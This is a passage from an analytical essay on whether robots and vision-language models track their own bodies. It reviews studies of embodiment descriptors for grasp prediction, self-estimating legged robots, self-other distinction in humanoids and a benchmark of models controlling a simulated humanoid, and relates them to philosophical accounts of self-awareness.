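In another experiment, Yaseen and colleagues trained a network with one gripper and scored it against the correct answers for the other. The network trained with the 85 mm gripper had a wrap-grasp overlap of 26.63% when scored for the 140 mm gripper. Almost every point it marked was right, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the points it should have marked. The network trained with the wider gripper scored 63.26%. For ordinary grasps, the two networks scored about the same, at 42.72% and 41.09%.

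The low score comes from the training labels. The narrow gripper fails to close around the large can from all five directions, so the can's side is labeled as background, as is the pitcher's. The network therefore has no successful example to teach it that wider jaws could grasp the can, and its labels don't distinguish a can that is 17 mm too wide from a pitcher that is 60 mm too wide. More attempts with the same gripper would only add failures.

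The wider gripper succeeds with both cans, so its training data include the shapes that the narrow gripper can wrap but don't show where the narrow gripper's limit lies. A network trained only on these data has no examples of a grasp failing because the large can didn't fit, so it should mark that can as graspable for the narrow gripper too.

This makes the figure of 63.26% puzzling. According to the caption, it is a score against the narrow gripper's answers. But 99.8% of the points that the network marked for wrap-grasping were correct, which is hard to explain if it was also marking objects too wide for the narrow gripper. The figure would make more sense as a score against the wide gripper's own answers, and one sentence in the paper can be read that way. The other network's low score is the same under either reading.

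The descriptor couldn't have helped much here either. Each network trained with a single gripper, so the 21 numbers never varied and the network could not learn what a different opening would mean. The remedy is to train on many bodies at once, as researchers did with the 30,000 arm designs described earlier. When one arm can't reach a point, another often can, and the network can learn which differences in their descriptions matter.

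The people in Mark's study worked out that they could sit on higher chairs while wearing the blocks, without having tried it. But these networks can revise their predictions for a new body only if somebody supplies examples from that body or from enough others. All of the robot attempts took place in simulation, so the predictions haven't been tested with real grippers and real cans.

### Bodies described in words

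A user can describe a robot to a vision-language model in a sentence or two, without listing its measurements. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tests whether such models' predictions reflect the description. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 images of everyday scenes and a description of one of seven robots. Six were cylinders 30 cm across and 50 cm high, each with a different tool for scooping, pushing, picking, lifting, cutting or collecting. The seventh was a humanoid with the same abilities as a person. Each model named the objects in view and what the robot could do with them, and the researchers compared these answers with people's labels for 100 kinds of object.

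The models' answers changed with the robot. For the humanoid, they often listed things that people do, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy, and left out pushing, which the researchers had labelled. For the cylindrical robots, the models made far fewer such suggestions and identified more of the objects that could be pushed. Part of this improvement reflects the scoring, which gave no credit for "throw" because it wasn't on the list of answers, even though a humanoid can throw a tennis ball.

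With the cylindrical robots, the models rarely credited a robot with something it couldn't do but often missed things it could do. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly included + missed)

Gemini had the best average for the cylindrical robots, 0.5. A model would get this score if it found, for example, 40 true possibilities, wrongly added 5 and missed 75. Jones and colleagues point out that such caution is good for safety but leaves a robot idle when it could be useful.

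Lifting and cutting were exceptions. The lifting robot could lift only what it could get underneath, yet GPT and Claude often classed objects on the ground as liftable. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models also classed a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot as cuttable. Some of these may be partly plastic, so not all of these answers are clearly wrong. The models seem to have used the verb in the description more reliably than the conditions attached to it.

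The design makes it hard to say how much the models reasoned about bodies. Each description names the robot's special action, so a model can improve its score by repeating the verb. A stricter experiment would keep the verb and change a measurement. For example, if the description lowered the scooping robot's limit from objects 30 cm wide to 10 cm, a model should remove a football from its list but keep a pebble. The three models were the latest available in September 2025, and newer ones might do better.

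Any test that relies on descriptions has a further problem. A model's answers vary when one rewords or repeats a question, so a change in the answer after a change in the described body may have nothing to do with the body. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) shows how easy this is to overlook. Its first version, from March, compared what models reported when they answered as a chef, a child, a wheelchair user and so on, and concluded that more than 90% of a scene's description depends on such context.

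Farzulla withdrew that conclusion in September. In the original data from one model, 363 of 3,213 usable responses listed no objects, 307 of them from the chef prompt. The analysis had counted every comparison with an empty list as a complete difference. Leaving these comparisons out raised the average overlap in wording from 0.095 to 0.121. The overlap is still low, but that doesn't show that the context caused the difference.

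Farzulla therefore ran a new experiment with 48 images, two smaller models and four roles: an ordinary observer, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. All four had the same task, to name three visible objects and a plausible use for each. Each question came in two wordings, and the models answered each version twice. Farzulla then measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference:

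| Model | Different role | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.315 | 0.300 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.284 | 0.311 |

For Qwen, changing the role made barely more difference than rewording the question, and the gap was too small to distinguish clearly from zero. For LLaVA, changing the role made less difference than rewording the question.

This doesn't show that the models ignore the body. Of the four roles, only the wheelchair user has a body that clearly changes what is possible, and the averages combine that role with the others. The models also had to give a plausible use for each object, which needn't be something the person in the role could do. Farzulla measured how much the answers differed, not whether they were right. But the experiment shows that a body-change test with language models needs a comparison with reworded descriptions of the same body and an independent record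 of what each body can do. Jones and colleagues had such a record and repeated their trials five times, but didn't compare different wordings of the same robot's description.

### What a description of the body leaves out

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys large models trained for reuse on many robots. It uses "embodiment gap" to mean the distance between what robots can share, such as a model or recordings, and what a particular robot needs to act. It places affordance predictions fairly far from action. A prediction can mark where to touch a mug, but it doesn't determine how a given arm should approach that place or keep hold of the mug.

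A model's predictions follow the robot's body more closely when the model receives a description of that body, because it can then account for the length of an arm or the arrangement of its joints. Domae and colleagues argue that these models still do not solve the problem of contact. How hard a gripper presses and how much an object slips depend on the shape and material of the fingers and on how the motors respond to commands.

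The 21-number descriptor doesn't capture every bodily change that affects what the robot can do. Suppose the rubber on the gripper's pads wears smooth, so that the soup can now slips out. The jaws still open to 85 mm, the can is still 68 mm wide, and all 21 numbers are the same as before. The network will therefore make the same prediction, even though the robot can no longer hold the can. A network can pass the test for one kind of bodily change and fail it for another, so anyone who claims that its predictions follow the body should specify which changes researchers have tried.

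The survey also bears on whether the robot or its engineers update its predictions when its body changes. Domae and colleagues complain that published success rates don't show how much new data engineers collected, how often they readjusted the robot and how often someone had to intervene. Two robots might both make correct predictions after a change of gripper, one because it detected the change and the other because a team spent a week retraining it. Only the first robot would resemble the people on blocks.

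### Which systems pass

The systems differ both in how they respond to a new body and in whose possibilities they predict:

| System | When the body changes | Whose possibilities it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People on blocks | Judgments improve over a series, without practice | Their own |
| Bumblebees | Behaviour differs with wingspan from bee to bee; nobody has altered a single bee | Their own, as far as the comparison shows |
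| Network trained on one robot's attempts | Predictions stay the same until it trains again | Those of the body it trained with |
| Network with an embodiment descriptor | Predictions can change as soon as the descriptor does | Those of whatever body the descriptor describes |
| Vision-language model given a description | Answers change, but often miss what the robot can do or ignore its limits | Those of the described robot, imperfectly |
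| Network trained only on people's outlines | Predictions stay the same | Those of a human hand |
| Model that predicts only a point of contact | Predictions stay the same, by design | Those of no body in particular |

A robot that kept training on its own attempts would pass slowly. After a change of gripper, its old predictions would lead to failed grasps, and training on those failures would gradually correct the predictions. The robot would be more like the locusts than the people in Mark's study, because it would have to attempt the grasps themselves. It would also have to keep trying some grasps that it expected to fail. Otherwise, a robot that received wider jaws would never find out that it could now hold the large can.

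If a network's predictions stay the same after a change of gripper, they could be described as false of the new gripper, still true of the old one, or only ever about the object. The test can't decide between these descriptions. It is more informative when the predictions change. Suppose a network rejects the large can, which is 102 mm wide, with the 85 mm gripper and accepts it with the 140 mm gripper. Both predictions are correct, but if they were about the can alone, one would have to be false. They are both correct because of a relation between the can and a gripper, which a sceptic who holds that affordance predictions concern only the object can't easily explain. But that gripper is the one in the descriptor, which may not be the one on the robot's arm.

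## Does a robot treat the body it predicts for as its own?

Yaseen and colleagues designed their network so that engineers can adapt it to a new robot by replacing only the descriptor. Nothing in the descriptor is learned, and it stays fixed until someone changes it. This design raises a problem for the view that the network represents the robot it runs on.

### Swapping two descriptors

Suppose that robots A and B have the same arm, but A's gripper opens to 85 mm and B's to 140 mm. Suppose also that the network has learned perfectly what each gripper can close around. Someone loads B's descriptor into robot A and shows it the 102 mm can. The network predicts that the gripper can close around the can, just as it would on robot B. It computes

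prediction = *G*(shape of the object, descriptor)

and neither input specifies which robot the network is running on. The descriptor therefore describes a body without marking it as the robot's own. In the same way, Perry's belief about the shopper with the torn sack fitted him without leading him to check his own cart.

What happens next depends on the gripper that is actually on the arm:

| Opening in the descriptor | Opening of the real gripper | Prediction for the can | Result |
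|---|---|---|---|
| 85 mm | 85 mm | Not graspable | The robot rightly leaves the can alone |
| 140 mm | 85 mm | Graspable | The robot tries and fails |
| 85 mm | 140 mm | Not graspable | The robot leaves a can it could have grasped |
| 140 mm | 140 mm | Graspable | The robot grasps the can |

In the second row, the prediction is false of robot A but true of robot B. An engineer deciding which gripper to buy could rely on it. The network's output is the same in both cases, so only how it is used could make it a mistake about A.

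### Does the wiring make the difference?

In a working robot, the network's output goes to the motors of one particular arm. On Bermúdez's 1998 argument, that connection is enough for the prediction to be about that arm. Robot A then has a false description of itself, much as a person can have a false belief about her own strength. If the same network ran on a laptop with no motors attached, its output would have no first-person content.

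Prosser would locate the first-person element in the step from output to movement. The network's calculation isn't first-person redundant, but the robot starts its own motors without checking which robot's gripper the descriptor describes. Prosser's "ι-relation" combines the relations that each person has only to herself, such as being able to raise her arm at will and receiving information through her own senses. A robot's wiring is a crude version of this, since commands go to one set of motors and readings come from one set of sensors, but the typed-in descriptor has no such connection to the body.

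Those who think self-awareness requires more can reply that a sprinkler is also wired to its own valve but isn't self-aware. By Peacocke's standard, a robot with a shared representation of itself should change the descriptor after failing with several large cans, which should alter its predictions for every other object. If it only lowered its score for cans, it would not be treating the descriptor as a description of itself.

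Sceptics can cite the swap as support, because the prediction concerns a can and a type of gripper, and the engineers matched the descriptor to the robot. Cappelen and Dever could add that impersonal information guides successful behaviour in the first and last rows. They seem right about the network alone. But the whole robot succeeds in those rows only because somebody selected the descriptor for the arm that would do the grasping, so its success still depends on a fact about which body is its own.

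### One body with two descriptions

In *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026) measured how much robot controllers depend on their connections to a body. A file describing a robot contains facts, such as the length of a leg, but also arbitrary conventions, such as whether bending a knee forwards counts as positive or negative. Two files with opposite conventions can describe the same knee, provided that the angle readings and motor commands used with each file follow its convention.

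The researchers tested three controllers that receive a description of the body and had learned to walk with 100 simulated robots. For 80 of these robots, they rewrote the description by reversing joint directions, changing which joint position counted as zero and reordering the parts. They converted the readings and commands to match, and checked that the physics stayed the same. The controllers' average score fell from 4,030.6 to 51.6. The new descriptions lowered the average score more than new bodies did, since the controllers averaged 1,489.6 on 98 robots they had never controlled.

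Reversing joint directions was enough to cause the collapse, leaving the controllers with 3.6% of their original score. This reversal changes both the description of the body and the signs of the readings and commands. The controllers kept 37.6% of their score and went on walking when Malladi and colleagues changed only the description, but kept 2.5% when only the signs were changed.

These controllers choose movements instead of predicting affordances, but the result helps show where a robot's connection to its body lies. A wrong description reduced their performance about as much as an unfamiliar robot did, while a wrong connection made them almost useless. In a separate modular system, a controller that received no description failed in the same way. It travelled 0.359 m on average before the reversal and moved slightly backwards after it.

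This doesn't show that the controllers treated a body as their own, since a car also becomes undriveable if someone reverses its steering. A second result is more suggestive. Malladi and colleagues trained three new controllers on randomly reversed joints, and these kept 80.6% of their score after a reversal, presumably because they had learned to use the description to interpret their sensor readings. The description can help with that only if it describes the body the readings come from. Loading another robot's description into the grasp network would only change which body its prediction is about, but it could make these controllers misinterpret their own sensor readings.

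### A body that nobody can swap

Baxter's network has no descriptor that an engineer could replace. If an engineer copies the whole network to a robot with a different gripper, the network's predictions will still reflect the limits of Baxter's gripper.

An engineer could adapt the small network for the 0.85 m arm to an arm with a reach of 1.10 m by replacing the learned number 85 with 110, but only after working out how the two learned numbers relate to reach. No other part of the system uses the arm's length. The network never represents the body separately, so it can't confuse its own body with another one.

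Musholt and Prosser would expect this of a system that acts without identifying itself. But such a network needs retraining when the body changes, just as somebody has to update a descriptor of the body. Robots that estimate their bodies from recent movement can avoid both retraining and manual updates, because they get the description from their own behaviour.

### Half a second of movement

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, built such a system for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that weighs 15.7 kg. It works in a loop:

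1. The robot stores its commands and sensor readings from the last 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds.
2. A network uses them to estimate properties of the body, including how far each joint can turn and how heavy the trunk is.
3. The estimates replace the corresponding numbers in the descriptor.
4. A second network receives this descriptor and the current readings, and chooses the next position for every joint.
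5. The robot moves, and the new readings replace the oldest ones.

The second step can use the effect of a load on the robot's acceleration. Suppose the legs push upwards with 40 newtons more than the total weight. Without a load, the robot accelerates at 40/15.7, or about 2.5 metres per second squared. With a 5 kg load, the same extra force gives 40/20.7, or about 1.9. The researchers trained the estimating network to match the known weights and joint limits of simulated robots, without giving it this formula.

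Li and colleagues then tested the real robot with a restricted front leg or with battery packs on its back. In one condition the walking network kept the descriptor of a standard Go2, and in the other it received the estimates. They ran ten trials of each combination and counted a trial as a failure if the robot fell or a joint moved too fast:

| Change to the robot | Successes with the standard descriptor | Successes with the estimated descriptor |
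|---|---|---|
| Front leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Front leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 |

The walking network was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the descriptor. Without the estimates, a robot with a restricted leg was using the description of an unrestricted robot, which is close to a real version of the swap. With the estimates, the robot used its stiff leg as a crutch. It still failed often in the hardest conditions, and the researchers tested only changes to joint range and weight.

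Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, left out the descriptor. They trained one network in simulation on a large variety of randomly generated legged and wheeled robots. The network receives joint readings but not the body's dimensions, and it can use many seconds of earlier movement, including movement before a fall. Training rewarded it for doing well over several attempts, so using what happened in an early failure to improve a later attempt increased its reward.

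On ten robot models absent from its training, LocoFormer covered an average of 96% of the distance towards a goal on its first attempt. Networks trained separately for each robot averaged 99%. A network that received the robot's dimensions but could use only 64 time steps of history averaged 78%. LocoFormer's result shows that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar body without being given its dimensions. The comparison doesn't show that the dimensions are useless, because the two designs also differ in memory.

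The researchers also cut off the lower legs of a real robot, a kind of damage not included in its training. At first it only stepped on the spot. After seven or eight seconds it began swinging its thighs much further and walked on what remained of its legs. In another test, they disabled the wheels of a rolling robot, and it switched to walking. It went back to rolling when the wheels worked again.

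*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes robots that model their own dynamics from robots that find an effective way to act without modelling themselves first. LocoFormer seems to belong to the second group, but its internal activity makes this less clear. Liu and colleagues ran it on four kinds of simulated humanoid and found that the activity in one layer was similar for all four at the start, but after five seconds had separated into a distinct cluster for each body. They call these clusters internal models of the bodies, which may be premature, because the clusters could instead reflect differences in how the bodies walk. One could test this by replacing the activity for one body with that for another and seeing whether the robot begins to move as if it had the other body.

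### Why it matters that a robot can correct itself

Unlike a typed-in descriptor, which can describe any robot, an estimate based on recent movement normally describes the robot that moved. If engineers install Li and colleagues' estimator on a second Go2, its estimates will soon fit the second robot without anyone choosing a new descriptor. The readings come from the same body that receives the commands, as in Prosser's ι-relation.

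This weakens the claim that all the content belongs to the designers. They decided that the system should estimate weight, but the robot's own movement determines the estimate. If the estimate is wrong, further movement can correct it. This comes close to meeting Bickhard's requirement that a system detect its own errors. But the estimator only computes a new estimate from newer readings, without detecting that the previous one was wrong.

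The estimates also describe what the body can do more than what it is. Li and colleagues used software to resist leg movement beyond a set range, and the estimator treated this as a change in the joint. It also counted the battery packs as part of the trunk's weight. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports a related criticism, that systems adapting from recent movement can merge the effects of a carried load with changes in the robot itself. The distinction between the robot and its load may not matter for walking, but it would matter if the robot had to decide whether to put something down or ask for a repair.

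The swap is still possible in another form. Suppose a technician connects robot A's estimator to robot B's sensors, while A's commands still go to A. B's legs won't follow those commands, so the sensor readings won't match them. But the estimator can encode the mismatch only as a change in weight or in the joints. It cannot represent that the readings come from the wrong robot. To do that, a robot would have to treat which body is its own as an open question.

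### Which of these bodies is mine?

A self-model is a robot's learned model of its own body. Earlier studies usually avoided the question of whether a robot treats the body it predicts for as its own by putting only one robot in view. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a second body in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. Proprioception is the sense of one's own posture, which a robot gets from sensors in its joints. The researchers used a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and a fixed camera about two metres in front of it.

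Separate software cut two silhouettes out of each picture, one of the robot and one of a person or another robot. Nobody labelled which was which, and the system received no measurements of the robot's body. One network turned the robot's joint angles and the direction it was facing into a short list of numbers, and another turned each silhouette into a similar list. The system then picked the silhouette whose list was most similar to the one from the joint angles and direction.

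The training signal came from time. A picture taken now must contain a silhouette that fits the robot's present posture, while a picture from another moment probably doesn't. Training therefore rewarded the networks for matching the present posture to the present picture and not to others. Within each picture, the two silhouettes received weights according to their similarity scores *s*:

weight ∝ e^(*s* / 0.003)

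Suppose two silhouettes score 0.80 and 0.79. Dividing the difference of 0.01 by 0.003 gives about 3.3, and e^3.3 is about 28, so the first silhouette gets roughly 28 times the weight of the second. When the researchers used 0.3 instead of 0.003, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy fell to 69%.

With the sharper weights, the system chose correctly in 99.69% of test pictures of the robot with a person, and in 99.50% of simulated pictures of it with an identical robot. The second result is more informative because the two robots differed only in posture. General vision-language models given the picture and the joint angles did much worse. GPT-5.5 scored 43% with a person and 62% with another robot, where guessing would score 50%. These models had no training on the task, so their results show only that they hadn't learned to match joint angles to a visible posture from their general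 training.

Chen and colleagues next used the chosen silhouettes to train a self-model, which predicts whether the robot's body occupies a point in space, given the robot's posture and position. Its predictions overlapped with the robot's true silhouette by 90%, matching a model trained only on correct silhouettes. When the researchers swapped half of the training silhouettes for those of the other body, the overlap fell to 11%. With fewer swaps, the model still predicted the robot's shape, but also a faint second body where the other one stood.

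The robot could use the self-model to plan movements. In 50 attempts to reach a small lamp, the planned hand position came within 100 mm of the lamp 44 times, close enough for the hand to switch it on. The researchers then put a board with a round hole in front of the lamp, and in 10 of 14 plans the hand reached the lamp through the hole. The robot also copied a person's whole-body poses with an average error of 36 mm, but it needed external support because the self-model doesn't include gravity or contact.

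The study defines the self as the visible body that changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes the cue as movement in response to the robot's commands, but the system used measured joint angles, so it should recognise the robot even when a person moves its arm. Its success also depended on the other body moving independently, because it could not distinguish the robot from a second one in exactly the same posture. A mirror could also cause errors by adding a silhouette that moves with the robot but is in a different place. Chen and colleagues tested only two candidates at a time and did not use a mirror. *MirrorBench* (2026) tests multimodal models with a mirror, following the test that Gordon Gallup introduced for chimpanzees in 1970.

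Unlike the reaching network, this system can misidentify itself. In about one simulated picture in 200, it takes the other robot's silhouette for its own. By Musholt's reasoning, that makes its choice more like "I am wearing a duffel jacket" than "I can reach that". The choice affects the self-model and therefore the robot's plans. But the self-model would predict the body of an identical G1 equally well if it received that robot's joint angles. The selected silhouette counts as the robot's own because the engineers compare it with readings from the robot's own joints. The robot finds out which visible body fits those readings without ever having to find out that the readings are its own.

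### A body the model can't feel

Vision-language models face a different difficulty when they control a body. In *HumanCLAW*, a study by Meta and several universities, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nine such models control of a simulated humanoid. The models had to find an object in a house, go up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. The study ran 1,218 episodes in 41 houses, and 597 of the episodes included sitting.

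Every half second, a model received the view from the humanoid's head and a written record of recent steps. It then output a command, such as to walk a given distance, turn by a given angle or sit at a given height. Separate software turned the command into realistic movement. Walls and furniture could block the humanoid, but it couldn't lose its balance, so failures were unlikely to come from poor motor control.

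| Model | Found the object | Reached it and stopped | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude-4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.8% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 46.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

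The last column covers only the 597 sitting episodes, so the best success rate, 16.8%, means about 100 successes. Newer models may do better.

Siyao and colleagues used fixed rules to assign one main cause to each failure. Across all nine models, 68% of the episodes in which a model found the object ended without reaching it. They attributed 34% of these failures to poor body awareness. This total included the 20% in which the humanoid was already within 20 cm of the object but the model kept moving the humanoid, and the 14% in which the humanoid was stuck against an obstacle while the model kept issuing forward commands. In another 30% of the failures, the model stopped too far away, which they classed as a mistake about distance.

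Even when the humanoid reached a seat, the models failed to make it sit there 71% of the time, and the researchers attributed 81% of these failures to body awareness. In 58% of all the failures, the humanoid sat down on nothing. In 14% it sat on the wrong object or the floor, and in 9% it touched the seat but then moved off it.

They conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness", meaning the ability to keep track, from moment to moment, of one's body, its location in the scene and the effects of one's latest actions. This definition is functional, so a system could meet it without experience, without the concept "I" and perhaps without any element that represents the system itself. Li and colleagues' robot meets part of it by estimating its own weight and joint limits. The definition leaves open whether such an estimate makes the robot aware of itself, which is what philosophers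 who ask about primitive self-awareness want to know.

The models also received no proprioception and no signal when the humanoid touched something. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have lacked an input rather than an ability. Prosser mentions Ian Waterman, who lost touch and proprioception below the neck at 19 and learned, with great difficulty, to control his limbs by watching them. Nobody would conclude from his difficulty that he lacked self-awareness.

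Sitting down is especially hard without these signals, because the humanoid has to turn its back to the seat and the camera then faces away from it. If the humanoid misses the seat, the cause may be a failure in the model's memory of where the seat was, or an earlier error in estimating the distance. Getting stuck is better evidence that the model failed to use information about the body, because a person could often infer that walking had stopped working from the written record, which included the forward commands and the model's descriptions of the camera images.

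The study by Chen and colleagues suggests that adding a list of joint angles might not fix the problem, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't use one to pick out the right body. A short message such as "your left foot is touching something" would be easier to use. Researchers could test each model in the same houses with neither signal, one of them, or both. If the contact messages prevented most of the failures caused by getting stuck, the models had mainly lacked information. If the models received the messages and still kept walking into furniture, it would be more plausible that they lacked the ability.

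### Comparison with the proposed additions

Some of the failures in HumanCLAW look more like a lack of the memory and map that Bermúdez requires than a lack of self-awareness. When models failed to find an object, the most common cause was incoherent searching (38%). After finding one, they sometimes turned away and couldn't locate it again. A better record of the house could solve both problems without adding anything that represents the humanoid.

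Li and colleagues' descriptor comes closer to the shared self-representation that Peacocke's account suggests, because a new estimate for one leg changes what the robot does with all four. But the robot uses the estimate only for walking. To pass the broken-finger test, a robot would have to use information from one activity, or from seeing the damage, in activities it hadn't yet tried. Chen and colleagues use their self-model for several tasks, but they trained a separate model of the left hand for reaching, and neither model updates itself when the body changes.

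LocoFormer goes a little way towards meeting Campbell's requirement. When Liu and colleagues ran a robot on two legs with no ankle motors, it fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. It used its record of the earlier attempts, so its own past failure affected what it did next. There is no evidence that it traced the falls to the missing motors, or that it could identify which of its records had become unreliable. Its memory also reaches back only about 18 seconds in the configuration the researchers describe, which is far too short to cover the case of the robot whose camera someone knocked on Tuesday.

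The humanoid that picks out its own silhouette has part of the capacity for thoughts like "that's me". It can choose the wrong individual, and its choice affects how it plans to move. But it hasn't shown that it can notice something new about the body in the picture, such as a bent arm, and change its behaviour accordingly.

A single experiment could combine these abilities. Two identical robots would move in front of a camera, then stand still while an experimenter fixed a visible brace to the knee of one of them. Each robot would have to work out from its joint readings which silhouette was its own, then decide from the picture whether to lower its estimate of what its leg could do. The robot with the brace should change its gait before taking a step, and the other should walk as before. If both changed their gait, they would have learned how a brace affects a leg without learning which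 of them was wearing it.
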